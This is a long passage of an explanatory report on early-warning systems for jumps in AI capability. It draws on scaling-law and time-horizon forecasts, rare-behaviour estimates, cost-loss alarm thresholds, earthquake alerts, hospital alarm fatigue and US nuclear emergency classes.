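A forecaster can also use one company's models to predict another's. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow fitted a trend to Meta's eight Llama 3 models, which range from 1 billion to 405 billion weights, and used it to estimate how much GPT-4.5 should improve on GPT-4. GPT-4.5 landed on the trend or slightly above it, despite its reputation as a disappointment. The trend only predicts the gains from more pretraining, so the forecast can be right about those and still miss an ability that matters, such as coding. In Transformer's article, Josh You of Epoch AI says he believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5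 was worse at coding than one of Anthropic's smaller models.

The hardest case for an alert system is an ability that no existing model has. One approach, hinted scaling laws (2026), gives small models part of a worked solution. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) instead gave small models extra training on the task itself. With this training, models began to succeed at a size where models without it still performed at chance. Training on more examples lowered the size at which success began.

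The researchers used this pattern to work backwards. Below a certain loss, performance on a task starts to climb in a roughly straight line. They call this loss the point of emergence, *E*, and describe how it depends on the number of practice examples, *D*:

*E*(*D*) = *k* × (log *D*)^*α* + *C*

Here *C* is a constant, not computation. The researchers measured small models after practice on different numbers of examples and used the results to find *k*, *α* and *C*. They then set *D* to the small number of examples in an ordinary prompt to estimate the point where a model should succeed without any practice. Models of different sizes perform similarly when their loss is the same, so they could use checkpoints from a single training run instead of training a new model for each measurement.

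They tested the method on four benchmarks where larger models had already succeeded. Using all the usable checkpoints of a 3-billion-weight model, they located the point of emergence accurately on every benchmark. They then removed the strongest checkpoints to see how early they could have predicted it. They could predict emergence from models with up to 4.3 times less training computation on MMLU, a broad exam, and 3.9 times less on school mathematics. On two language tests, the figures were only 2.3 and 1.9. The mathematics figure is a best case, because a forecast from somewhat stronger checkpoints narrowly failed.

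If training computation grows fivefold a year, as it did in the largest runs, a 4.3-fold increase would take about eleven months and a 1.9-fold increase about five. Either could be long enough to build a safeguard that takes three months. But leading models have often improved without much more computation, so the ability could arrive sooner.

Snell and colleagues also tried a task closer to the frontier, a difficult programming benchmark called APPS, on which Meta's Llama 2 models solved almost no problems. They predicted that the series would begin to succeed at about 325 billion weights, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. They could not check this prediction because the largest Llama 2 model has 70 billion. They also doubt that training on one task will reveal abilities that combine many skills, as the work of AI agents often does. Many of the most dangerous abilities combine skills in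 this way.

### Estimating rare behaviour from a small test

Even an accurate test of a nearly finished model can miss behaviour that appears only once in many thousands of conversations. Suppose one question in 100,000 draws a dangerous answer. A test with 1,000 questions will find no dangerous answers 99% of the time. Once users have asked a million questions, at least one dangerous answer is almost certain.

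*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to estimate, before release, the risk that a model will give dangerous answers. The researchers measure how likely each question is to draw such an answer, even if the chance is tiny, rather than recording only whether one appeared. They convert this probability, *p*, into a score, −log(−log *p*), which spreads out the very small values. Among the riskiest questions, the highest score tends to rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of questions. The researchers therefore fit a line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extend it to the number of questions they expect after release.

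To check the method, they had a model write 100,000 questions about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from small samples of these questions and compared the forecasts with results from much larger samples. When they used 900 questions to predict the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all the sample sizes and models they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been much further off, although most of the probabilities were very small.

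A forecast that is too low is more dangerous than one that is too high because it falsely reassures the developer. Jones and colleagues made this mistake 34% of the time, while a simpler statistical method made it 72% of the time. In a more realistic version, where the model answered each question many times, they correctly predicted three times out of four whether at least one question would succeed more than half the time.

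The tests covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of questions, whereas a popular model may receive billions. The method also assumes that users will ask the same kinds of questions as the testers, but attackers won't, because they change their approach when one fails. A developer can partly make up for this by continuing to measure after release, when the highest probability measured so far would show how close the model is to the behaviour in question. Before release, the lead time is probably only days or weeks, because the developer can't start measuring until there is a model to question.

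### How METR fits a time horizon

The methods described so far each make a separate prediction about a planned model. A trend line is simpler, because it assumes that the next models will continue the progress of the last ones. METR's time horizon is the best-known example.

METR first fits a curve to each model's results. If *t* is the time a task takes a skilled human, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon and *β* is the steepness of the curve, the chance of success is

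P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

With *β* = 1, a model with a four-hour horizon would complete one-hour tasks 80% of the time and 16-hour tasks 20% of the time. METR then plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date, fits a straight line to the points, and calculates the doubling time from the slope.

The forecast depends on the trend line's start date. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the time horizon doubles about every 196 days for all models since 2019 and every 89 days for those since 2024. Over a year, the first rate multiplies the horizon by 3.6 and the second by 17. If the best model has a horizon of 5 hours and a company wants its safeguards ready by the time a model reaches 40 hours, it has three doublings to prepare, which take 19 months at the slower rate and 9 months at the faster one.

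A straight trend line assumes a constant rate, but progress seems to have sped up around 2024. A line fitted to the whole period averages the slower years with the faster ones. A line fitted only to recent models reflects the current pace better, but it rests on fewer models, so one unusual result can change it more. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* notes that METR had only six data points when it first suggested a faster trend. The post also reports a similar speed-up in early 2024 in the Epoch Capabilities Index, so the change is less likely to be a fluke of METR's tasks. It attributes much of the speed-up to reinforcement learning and predicts that progress will slow in 2026 or 2027, once that method takes up a large share of spending.

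The trend also depends on which success rate is used. A reader of the post pointed out that the 80% horizon had risen quickly until OpenAI's o3 model in 2025 and then returned to its earlier slope, while the 50% horizon had not clearly slowed. Another reader cited METR staff who suspected that noise had inflated the 50% estimates for recent models.

Part of the speed-up may come from the time-horizon scale itself. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that every doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Among tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A trend line that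 starts while the best models are in the 2-to-30-minute range will look steeper than their improvement justifies.

The human times are uncertain as well. METR averages the times of people who completed a task and leaves out those who failed. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that counting the failures raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. If the people METR timed were consistently faster or slower than typical experts, the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, because an error that affects all models equally shifts the trend line without changing its slope. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler had no data to check. An alert system can therefore rely more on the doubling time than on the horizon,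 which is a problem if its threshold is a fixed number of hours.

### Running out of long tasks

METR can't measure a model's 50% horizon if the model completes nearly every task. AISI had the same problem with its cyber tasks. Each time the horizon doubles, METR needs tasks that are twice as long. It has to write them, check that a model can't cheat on them and, ideally, pay experts to complete them.

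In January 2026, METR increased the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR's *February 2026 progress report* described the enlarged set as "nearly saturated". By May, METR regarded time-horizon estimates above 16 hours as unreliable with these tasks, though an alert system would most need reliable estimates at the top of the range.

In November, METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The measurements include much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker where success depends on judgement. When METR asked models to design new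 AI evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

A similar gap appears in everyday work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compared benchmark trends with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. The length of real tasks that AI could complete at OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. Naam concludes that the benchmark charts badly mislead people about what AI can do now and how fast it is improving. What this means for an alert system depends on the danger it is meant to detect. Tasks with a clear test of success may be a good guide to AI's ability to carry out cyberattacks, where an attacker can see whether a break-in worked, but a poor guide to its ability to run a research programme.

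A trend based on release dates also leaves out models that companies haven't released. According to the blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the argument that one Anthropic model jumped ahead while the underlying pace stayed the same is plausible only if the company's unreleased models are ignored.

### What forecasters got right and wrong

Expert forecasters can combine all these signals, but there is little evidence on how well they do. *Beyond benchmarks*, by Mogensen and Stockton, reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR came third among forecasters who predicted how AI capabilities would advance during 2025. She did better than most of the others, but her rank doesn't show how close her predictions were to what happened.

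People who study the pace of AI progress professionally have also underestimated large changes. Zvi reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up research by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and that METR's team did not expect a substantial acceleration. METR then estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed.

Other forecasts were too bold, at least on some measures. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, describes AI systems that speed up the development of their successors. Zvi considers the acceleration at Anthropic several months ahead of the scenario's schedule. Naam finds that the real tasks AI completes at OpenAI are much shorter than the scenario implies. Both may be right, since AI can speed up research a good deal without being able to finish long projects alone. Forecasters therefore need to state exactly what they are predicting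 before anyone can score their forecasts.

Cotra recommends the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel partly for this reason. It asks 100 to 200 AI experts, economists and successful forecasters for detailed predictions about the next six months, one year and five years. The predictions cover benchmark scores and events outside the laboratory, such as whether companies will report hiring fewer people because of AI. The panel also records people's reasons, so it can show over time which view of AI has predicted events best.

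Cotra also wants forecasters to have better data. According to Mogensen and Stockton, she proposes that companies publish their highest internal benchmark scores on fixed dates, perhaps every three months, instead of waiting for a release. Forecasters would see results sooner, and companies would not have to reveal the models themselves.

Her other indicators concern how companies use AI in their own work. She would count software changes that AI mostly wrote and mostly reviewed, since this shows how much work proceeds with little human involvement. The share of code that AI writes doesn't show that, because people may still check every line. She would also track how much authority over higher-level decisions companies hand to AI. These are lagging indicators of what the current model can do, but they may be leading indicators for the next model if AI is helping to build it.

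Finally, she wants more randomised trials, in which chance decides who may use AI for a task. METR's 2025 trial found that AI slowed experienced programmers down. A later trial suggested that AI sped them up, but problems with its method make the result uncertain. Trials are slow, so in an alert system they work best as a check on faster but less reliable measures, such as employees' estimates of how much AI helps them.

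| Signal | What it measures | Who can see it | Lead time | Record so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | Capacity for large training runs | Anyone who follows sales and construction | Often a year or more | Limits the size of a run but doesn't predict abilities |
| Training computation | Operations used in a run | The developer; outsiders can estimate it | Weeks or months | Rose with each GPT model until GPT-5 |
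| Algorithmic efficiency | Performance per unit of computation | The developer first, outsiders after release | Possibly months for the developer, little or none for outsiders | Explains GPT-5 in hindsight |
| Milestone maps | Progress on abilities that others depend on | Anyone who can bring experts together | Unknown, since the example map has no dates | Example map untested; its main canary had no agreed test |
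| Scaling laws | Trends across smaller models | Mostly developers | Up to a thousandfold in computation | Good for loss and for abilities that small models already show |
| Extra training of small models | When a missing ability should appear | Anyone with the weights and a set of practice tasks | 1.9 to 4.3 times the computation, or 5 to 11 months at fivefold growth a year | Accurate on four older benchmarks, unverified near the frontier |
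| Rare-behaviour estimates | The riskiest answers in a large number of conversations | The developer and testers with close access | Probably days or weeks before release | Within a factor of ten in 72% of misuse forecasts |
| Time-horizon trend | Length of tasks that models complete | The public, for released models | 9 or 19 months for three doublings, depending on the start date | Stable doubling time, uncertain horizons, too few long tasks by early 2026 |
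| Expert forecasts | Experts' combined judgement | The public, if published | Six months to five years on the expert panel | Mixed; some experts underestimated the acceleration in 2026 |
| AI's share of company work | Work and decisions handed to AI | The company, unless it publishes the figures | None for the current model, possibly months for the next | Too new to judge |

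## Where to set the alarm

Someone has to choose the threshold at which an indicator sets off the alarm. As with the river gauge, a lower threshold gives people more time but causes more false alarms. Seismologists have worked out this trade-off in detail for earthquakes, where the time between the first signal and the damage is often less than a minute.

### Seconds of warning in an earthquake

Nobody can predict when an earthquake will start. Instruments near the fault can detect one that has started and send people further away alerts that travel faster than the shaking. But large and small earthquakes begin the same way, with a slip at one point on a fault. In a large earthquake the slip keeps spreading, so the magnitude becomes clear only as it grows.

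*The limits of earthquake early warning* (Minson, Meier and colleagues, 2018) calculates how much warning an ideal system could give, with no delays and perfect knowledge of how far the slip has spread. In one example, a magnitude 8 earthquake starts off the coast of northern California and spreads south towards San Francisco. This is a favourable case because the earthquake starts far from the city. The paper measures shaking as a percentage of *g*, the acceleration due to gravity. Shaking of 2% of *g* is light, while 20% is very strong.

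| Expected shaking that triggers the alert | Time of alert after the start | Magnitude so far | Warning before that shaking arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% of *g* | 20 seconds | 7.0 | 48 seconds |
| 5% of *g* | 38 seconds | 7.4 | 33 seconds |
| 10% of *g* | 54 seconds | 7.6 | 19 seconds |
| 20% of *g* | 67 seconds | 7.7 | 8 seconds |

Suppose a resident of San Francisco worries only about very strong shaking. If she waits until the system predicts very strong shaking, she has 8 seconds before it arrives. If the system needs 2 seconds to deliver the alert and she needs 3 to get under a desk, she has 3 seconds to spare. If she acts on the alert for light shaking, she has about 55 seconds before the very strong shaking arrives. But at that point the earthquake has only reached magnitude 7, and it is more likely to stop early than to grow to magnitude 8, so most of the time she would get under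 the desk unnecessarily.

A lower threshold doesn't always give more warning time. *Exploring end-to-end earthquake early warning performance in large earthquakes* replays the magnitude 7.8 earthquake that struck Türkiye in February 2023. Very close to the epicenter, alerts arrived at almost the same moment under all three thresholds. Likewise, if AI progress truly broke from its trend, setting the alarm at a lower point on the old trend line would hardly make it go off sooner.

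Even when an earthquake's magnitude is known, shaking at a given place often differs from the best estimate by a factor of two. In *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy*, Minson, Baltay and colleagues (2019) simulated 10 million earthquakes across California, using a hypothetical warning system that had the full magnitude of each earthquake the moment it began. They counted the alerts for a user who suffers damage when shaking exceeds 20% of *g*.

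| Chance of damage that triggers an alert | Damaging earthquakes missed | Alerts that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 98% | 6% |
| 50% | 72% | 31% |
| 10% | 27% | 70% |

The system misses so many because small earthquakes are far more common than large ones. Only a tiny fraction of small earthquakes shake the ground much harder than expected, but these still outnumber the large earthquakes that the system expects to cause damage. Similarly, if AI companies produce many models that each have a small chance of a dangerous ability, most of the dangerous models might be ones that had looked safe.

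California's public earthquake warning system uses a low threshold. ABC7 San Francisco's *Why Bay Area residents received alerts for Mendocino quake* (2026) puts the minimum for an alert at "weak" shaking. When a magnitude 5.6 earthquake struck Mendocino County in June 2026, more than a million people received an alert, according to CBS News' *Northern California 5.6 magnitude earthquake prompts ShakeAlerts for over 1 million people* (2026). Some were as far away as Oakland, where the shaking was minimal.

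### Why most alarms about rare events are false

Suppose a capability jump has a 5% chance of happening in any quarter, and an indicator goes off before 80% of jumps but also in 10% of the quarters without one. About 70% of its alarms would be false, even though those rates make it sound reliable.

In 1,000 such quarters, 50 have a jump and 950 are quiet. The indicator goes off before 40 of the 50 jumps and in 95 of the quiet quarters. Of its 135 alarms, 40 are right, which is about 30%. In general, if *b* is the chance of a jump, *h* the share of jumps the indicator catches and *f* the share of quiet quarters in which it goes off, then

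share of alarms that are right = *bh* / (*bh* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

The alarm is still very informative, because the chance of a jump is 30% when it sounds, compared with 5% overall. When it stays silent, the chance falls to about 1%, since only 10 of the 865 silent quarters have a jump.

| Chance of a jump per quarter | Jumps caught | Quiet quarters with an alarm | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
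| 5% | 80% | 10% | 30% |
| 1% | 80% | 10% | 7% |
| 20% | 80% | 10% | 67% |
| 5% | 40% | 2% | 51% |
| 5% | 64% | 1% | 77% |

The first three rows describe the same indicator, whose alarms are right 7% of the time if jumps are rare and 67% of the time if they are common. Judging an alarm therefore requires some estimate of how often jumps happen. The fourth row shows what a higher alarm threshold might do. About half the alarms are right, but the indicator misses 60% of jumps.

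In the last row, people act only when two indicators like the first one go off together. This rule gives the most reliable alarms in the table but misses more than a third of jumps. It also assumes that the two indicators' errors are independent. Two AI tests that use the same harness or similar tasks would often be wrong at the same time, so the second would add much less.

In practice, the 80% and the 10% would be guesses. Over five years, a company could expect one jump and about two false alarms, which is far too few events to tell whether an indicator catches 80% of jumps or 50%. Researchers can check an indicator against past models, but they already know when those models improved and may choose an indicator that happens to fit.

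### When a doubtful alarm is worth acting on

An alarm that is wrong 70% of the time can still be worth acting on. Weather forecasters have a simple rule for such cases. Let *p* be the chance of the event, *C* the cost of preparing for it, and *L* the loss that preparation would avert. Someone who prepares pays *C* whatever happens. Someone who doesn't prepare loses *L* if the event occurs, so the expected loss is *p* × *L*. Preparing is cheaper on average when

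*p* > *C* / *L*

*The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) applies the rule to Aesop's fable. If six villagers each lose an hour's work worth $10, a response costs $60. If the wolf would otherwise kill three sheep worth $200 each, the response averts a loss of $600. The boy should therefore shout whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%. Up to 90% of his warnings could be false, and he would still be serving the village well.

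Now suppose that preparing for a capability jump costs $1 million and averts a loss of $20 million. The company should then prepare whenever the chance of a jump is above 5%, which is the cost divided by the loss averted. If 30% of alarms are right, ignoring one has an expected cost of about $6 million, while preparing costs $1 million. Acting on the alarm would still be worthwhile if jumps happened in only 1% of quarters, because about 7% of alarms would then be right. If jumps happened in 0.5% of quarters, only 4% of alarms would be right, and ignoring them would be cheaper.

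Over 1,000 quarters with a 5% chance of a jump in each, a company would lose $1 billion if it never prepared and spend $1 billion if it always prepared. If it followed the indicator, it would spend $135 million on responses and lose $200 million to the ten missed jumps, a total of $335 million. The indicator is so valuable here because the chance of a jump equals the cost-loss ratio, so a company without one would have no reason to prefer always preparing or never preparing. According to CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, a forecast is always worth most when the two are equal.

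Under the same rule, different responses to a signal need different thresholds. Getting under a desk takes little effort. Train operators can slow their trains and speed up again if the shaking stays weak. But an emergency shutdown of a nuclear power plant costs more than $250 million, so Minson and colleagues doubt that earthquake alerts are much use for that purpose. They also considered a user whose potential damage is 100 times the cost of acting. Acting at a 50% chance of damage would cut that user's losses by 28%, while acting at a 5% chance would cut them by 80%, even though 79% of the alerts would then be false. An AI developer could likewise repeat a test on weak evidence but require much stronger evidence before stopping a training run.

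The rule depends on several assumptions:

- *Preparation averts the whole of* L. If a safeguard would stop only half the harm, only that half counts, and the threshold doubles.
- *Each response costs the same and lasts only once.* This may make the rule too cautious about false alarms in AI. A safeguard that a company builds too early may still be useful for a later model.
- *The aim is the lowest average cost over many decisions.* An average treats one loss of $20 million like 20 losses of $1 million, although the single loss might bankrupt a company.
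- *People act on every warning.* In the fable, the villagers stop coming.

*The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses* (Stephenson, 2025) examines the third assumption. In its example, a hazard occurs on one day in 30, and preparing costs a tenth of the loss. The average monthly cost is lowest when the forecaster gives false alarms on 8% of quiet days, but the best rate for limiting the cost of unusually bad months is 23%. Anyone who could not recover from a large loss should therefore accept more false alarms than the simple rule suggests.

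The fourth assumption has the opposite effect. Roulston and Smith modelled users who pay less attention to warnings when more of them are false. In one version, the share of users who respond equals the probability that triggers a warning, so a 30% threshold gets a response from 30% of them. The best threshold is then about 58%, even if responding costs almost nothing. This version assumes that forecasts of 90% are as common as forecasts of 10%. When confident forecasts are rare and users are very intolerant of false alarms, raising the threshold saves less than 5%. Roulston and Smith say little is known about how false alarms actually affect people's responses. A pre-set response can partly avoid the problem by making a named person responsible for acting.

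For AI, people disagree most about the numbers. Past jumps in other technologies give only a rough idea of *p*. *C* may include much more than engineers' time, because a company that delays a model could lose customers to a competitor, and the public would have to wait for the model's benefits. *L* could be anything from a few days of disruption to a catastrophe that nobody can quantify. Someone who thinks human extinction is a realistic possibility may put *L* so high that almost any alarm justifies almost any response, while someone who expects only minor harm may reject a costly response to the same alarm. It is also unclear how much harm one company can avert if its competitors release similar models without safeguards.

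People can use the rule without agreeing on *L*. If an alarm is right 30% of the time, preparing is worthwhile if it averts a loss of more than about 3.4 times its cost. People with very different views of AI may all accept that a cheap response meets this condition, but they probably won't all accept that a long pause in development does.

### How far below the critical threshold

The cost-loss rule helps decide whether to act on an alarm, but the alarm must also come early enough. The lead time a company needs is the sum of three periods:

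required lead time = evaluation interval + decision time + preparation time

The lead time must include the whole interval between evaluations, because a model may cross the warning threshold the day after a test. If a company tests every three months, takes one month to decide, and needs four months to build a safeguard, it needs eight months of lead time.

The warning threshold has to be low enough that capability takes eight months to grow from there to the critical threshold. If capability doubles every *d* months and the company needs *T* months, then

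warning threshold = critical threshold × 2^(−*T*/*d*)

If capability doubles every four months, it will double twice in eight months, so the alarm must be set at a quarter of the critical level. If it doubles every two months, it will double four times in the same period, so the alarm must be set at a sixteenth. If the critical level were a 40-hour time horizon, the alarm would be set at 10 hours in the first case and 2.5 hours in the second.

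This calculation only works for a measure that can meaningfully double, such as a length of time. The Epoch Capabilities Index has an arbitrary scale, so a quarter of a score is meaningless. A company using that index would subtract points instead. If the index rose by 15 points a year, eight months would correspond to 10 points.

| Warning threshold, as a share of the critical level | Warning if capability doubles every 8 months | Every 4 months | Every 2 months |
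|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 8 months | 4 months | 2 months |
| One quarter | 16 months | 8 months | 4 months |
| One sixteenth | 32 months | 16 months | 8 months |

The table also shows that a threshold can give too little warning if progress speeds up after a company sets it. Suppose the company set its threshold at a quarter of the critical level because capability was doubling every four months. If the doubling time then falls to two months, the warning shrinks from eight months to four. In the worst case, the next test is three months away and the decision takes another month, so the engineers would start their four-month job on the day the model reached the critical level. If progress sped up only after the first doubling, the warning would last six months, and the safeguard would be two months late.

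The warning a threshold gives can shrink within months. Between November 2025 and February 2026, AISI's estimate of the doubling time for cyber tasks fell from eight months to 4.7. A threshold at half the critical level would have given eight months' warning under the first estimate but less than five under the second.

A company could protect itself against faster progress by setting the alarm at a sixteenth of the critical level from the start. But if capability kept doubling every four months, the alarm would sound 16 months ahead, twice as early as necessary, and the company would have to act on a much less certain forecast. Alternatively, it could act when it expects to reach the critical level within eight months. The alarm level would then fall as progress sped up, but the forecast would lag behind a sudden acceleration.

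The company could also reduce the lead time it needs. Testing every month instead of every three would cut it from eight months to six. If the company also settled its response in advance and could decide in a day, it would need about five. If it had also built most of the safeguard already, with a month of work left, it would need only two. At a doubling time of four months, the warning threshold could then rise from a quarter of the critical level to about 70%. The company would get fewer false alarms and could wait for better evidence.

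### Retesting after a set growth in computation

Early safety frameworks tried to tie the timing of evaluations to the pace of progress. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, published in May 2024, aimed for tests every time a model's effective compute had grown sixfold and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Effective compute combines model size, the amount of data, computation and algorithmic progress. Google DeepMind estimated that a sixfold increase would correspond roughly to a model 2 to 2.5 times as large.

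Google DeepMind built a safety buffer into its early warning tests. It wanted to be confident that a model would pass them while still at least one testing interval away from the critical level. A pass meant that the model might reach that level before the next round of tests.

Such an interval automatically gets shorter when development speeds up. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, a sixfold increase would take a little over nine months. If it grew thirtyfold, it would take about six. Tests on fixed dates do not adjust this way. Google DeepMind designed the buffer to cover the gap between rounds of testing, but by the calculation above, a developer also needs time to decide and prepare, unless the safeguard is ready before the alarm.

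The forum post *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious* points out that DeepMind aimed to follow its testing schedule but did not commit to it. Effective compute also doesn't measure gains from a better harness or longer reasoning time.

Google DeepMind still described early-warning tests as the core of its assessments in a September 2025 update. Some policies now also set calendar deadlines. Under the 2026 revision of its policy, Anthropic publishes a report on its models' capabilities and risks every three to six months, according to *Anthropic Revises AI Safety Policy with Risk Reports*. If a company tested only every six months, capability could grow almost threefold between tests when doubling every four months, and eightfold when doubling every two.

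### Tests that read too low or reach their limit

The lead-time calculation assumes that the test measures capability correctly. If it registers only half of a model's capability, the alarm comes one doubling time late. With a threshold at a quarter of the critical level and a doubling time of four months, the warning time falls from eight months to four, as it would if progress were twice as fast.

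Errors of this size are realistic, since two changes to the settings almost tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. A developer can reduce the risk by running its tests with several harnesses and using the highest score. It can also measure how close a model comes to completing tasks it still fails. Google DeepMind (2024) described research on such measurements as a possible part of an early warning system.

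A measure can also saturate, meaning that its reading stops rising while the thing it measures continues to grow. Minson and colleagues describe how the real-time estimate for the magnitude 9.0 earthquake off Japan in 2011 levelled off near magnitude 8, because the system could not distinguish anything larger using the range of wave frequencies it relied on. A magnitude 9 earthquake releases about 32 times as much energy as a magnitude 8.

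In May 2026, METR could reliably measure time horizons only up to about 16 hours. An alarm set at 40 hours would have been useless, because nobody could have trusted a reading that high. A warning threshold at a quarter of that level, 10 hours, would have been measurable. A low warning threshold is therefore useful even if no test can yet measure the critical level. A developer can also treat a nearly perfect score as an alarm, because the test can no longer measure how quickly the model is improving.

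### Alarm fatigue

An accurate alarm is useless if people have stopped responding to it. Hospitals have studied this problem closely because intensive care monitors sound so often. *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework* puts the rate in adult units at about 820 alarms per patient per day, or one every two minutes. It cites studies in which more than 80% of alarms required no medical action. Staff who hear such alarms repeatedly may respond late or not at all.

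*Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* cites research in which 86% to 99.5% of alarms were false, and reports that nurses ignored alarms or switched them off when they should not have. The US Food and Drug Administration and the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, have attributed deaths to alarm fatigue.

*Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* cites a very different count, in which only 15.3% of alarms were false and 70.8% were valid. Much of the disagreement may come from differing definitions. If a patient's oxygen level drops but recovers within seconds, the alarm is accurate, but the nurse has nothing to do. *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* counts an alarm as actionable only if staff are expected to intervene within a set time, and reports that fewer than 23% of alarms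 in intensive care meet that standard.

The same distinction applies to AI. A test may correctly show that a model has crossed a warning threshold, but if the developer has planned no response, its staff will learn to ignore such results. To avoid alarm fatigue, a developer should therefore count the alarms that led to no useful action as well as the false ones.

A single indicator that goes off every couple of years won't exhaust staff the way hospital monitors do, but a large developer may run dozens of tests on every model. If it ran 50 independent tests each quarter, and each had a 10% chance of a false alarm, it would average five false alarms a quarter and have at least one in almost every quarter. Staff might soon treat alarms as routine. Raising the alarm threshold for each test would help, as would requiring several different tests to agree before anyone outside the testing team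 has to respond.

Rare false alarms can also do damage if they are widely noticed. In December 2025, phones in the San Francisco Bay Area received a warning of a magnitude 5.9 earthquake in Nevada that had not happened. According to SFist's *Another Technical Glitch Caused False Earthquake Alerts to Go Out* (2026), the probable cause was a faulty power system at one monitoring station. Five members of Congress wrote to the US Geological Survey, which runs the system, to stress the importance of public trust. A higher threshold would not necessarily have prevented this alert, because the fault was in the equipment.

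Unnecessary alarms do not always reduce trust. Minson and colleagues suggest that frequent earthquake alerts could serve as practice, since getting under a desk takes only a few seconds, but they note that there is no robust research on what the public wants from such alerts. If frequent alarms could also serve as practice for AI developers, the lowest warning threshold should trigger something quick, such as repeating the test and checking that the safeguard plan is up to date. Staff would then practise the response each time the alarm went off, even if it was false.

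## Alert levels that fix the action in nuclear plants, banks and stock markets

An AI developer with well-chosen warning thresholds can still ignore an alarm that comes at a bad time. In US nuclear plants, banks and stock markets, rules remove much of that choice by requiring someone to act once a measurement reaches a set level, often by a fixed deadline.

### Four emergency classes at nuclear plants

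The United States introduced its present nuclear emergency classes after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. The federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), explains in *Emergency Classification* that the classes group events by their consequences and by the response needed on and off the site.

| Class | State of the plant | Radioactive release | Main action |
|---|---|---|---|
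| Unusual Event | Safety may be declining | None that needs a response off the site | Notify the authorities |
| Alert | Safety has declined substantially, or may have | At most a fraction of the federal guidelines | Staff the emergency centres on the site |
| Site Area Emergency | Major functions that protect the public have failed or probably will | Above the guidelines only near the site boundary | Staff the emergency centre for off-site work and send out monitoring teams |
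| General Emergency | The reactor core has suffered substantial damage or soon will, and the containment may fail | Above the guidelines beyond the immediate site | Recommend that people nearby evacuate or take shelter |

The guidelines are radiation doses at which officials should consider protecting the public, for example by evacuating an area.

With emergency action levels, operators don't have to debate during a fault whether it amounts to a "substantial" decline in safety. The NRC defines these levels as "pre-determined, site-specific, observable triggers" for putting a plant in one of the four classes. A trigger may be a reading on a particular radiation monitor or an event such as a fire in a certain building.

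The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #47* gives the example of a plant that is losing its sources of electricity. A reactor needs power for cooling even after it shuts down. When only one backup source is left, the operators declare an Alert. If that source fails too, they declare a Site Area Emergency, and if the loss of all power is prolonged, a General Emergency. They choose the level by counting the remaining power sources and timing the outage, without having to estimate how likely the fuel is to melt.

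When several triggers apply at once, the most serious one determines the emergency class. A plant with four conditions at the Unusual Event level and one at the Site Area Emergency level declares a Site Area Emergency. Averaging the conditions would hide the most serious one, much as a general capability index can hide a jump in cyber skills.

Federal rules also give staff at most 15 minutes to classify and declare an emergency once the control room has indications that the plant has passed an action level. They then have another 15 minutes to notify state and local authorities. Half an hour can therefore pass before anyone outside the plant knows, and emergency planners have to subtract that from the lead time.

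The company that runs the plant declares the alert level. According to an NRC fact sheet, it must also act immediately to keep the plant safe and recommend ways to protect the public. State and local officials decide whether to evacuate anyone. According to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Emergency Preparedness at Nuclear Plants*, state response directors may extend protective actions beyond the planning zones. The alert level thus triggers the less disruptive early steps automatically, while the most disruptive one is left to people who can weigh the weather, the roads and the time of day.

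The plant lowers its class once the triggering condition has ended and the site has met its other requirements for standing down.

The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's association, published a method for choosing the triggers, *Development of Emergency Action Levels for Non-Passive Reactors*, in 2012. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) discussed it in public meetings and endorsed it in a letter of March 2013. Each plant adapts the method to its own equipment. Changing a plant's scheme is slow. The owner of the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania applied to adopt the new method in March 2015 and was still sending the NRC more information in January 2016. The NRC approved the change by amending the licences of both reactors. A company that needs a licence amendment can't quietly move a trigger on the day its instrument readings get close to it.

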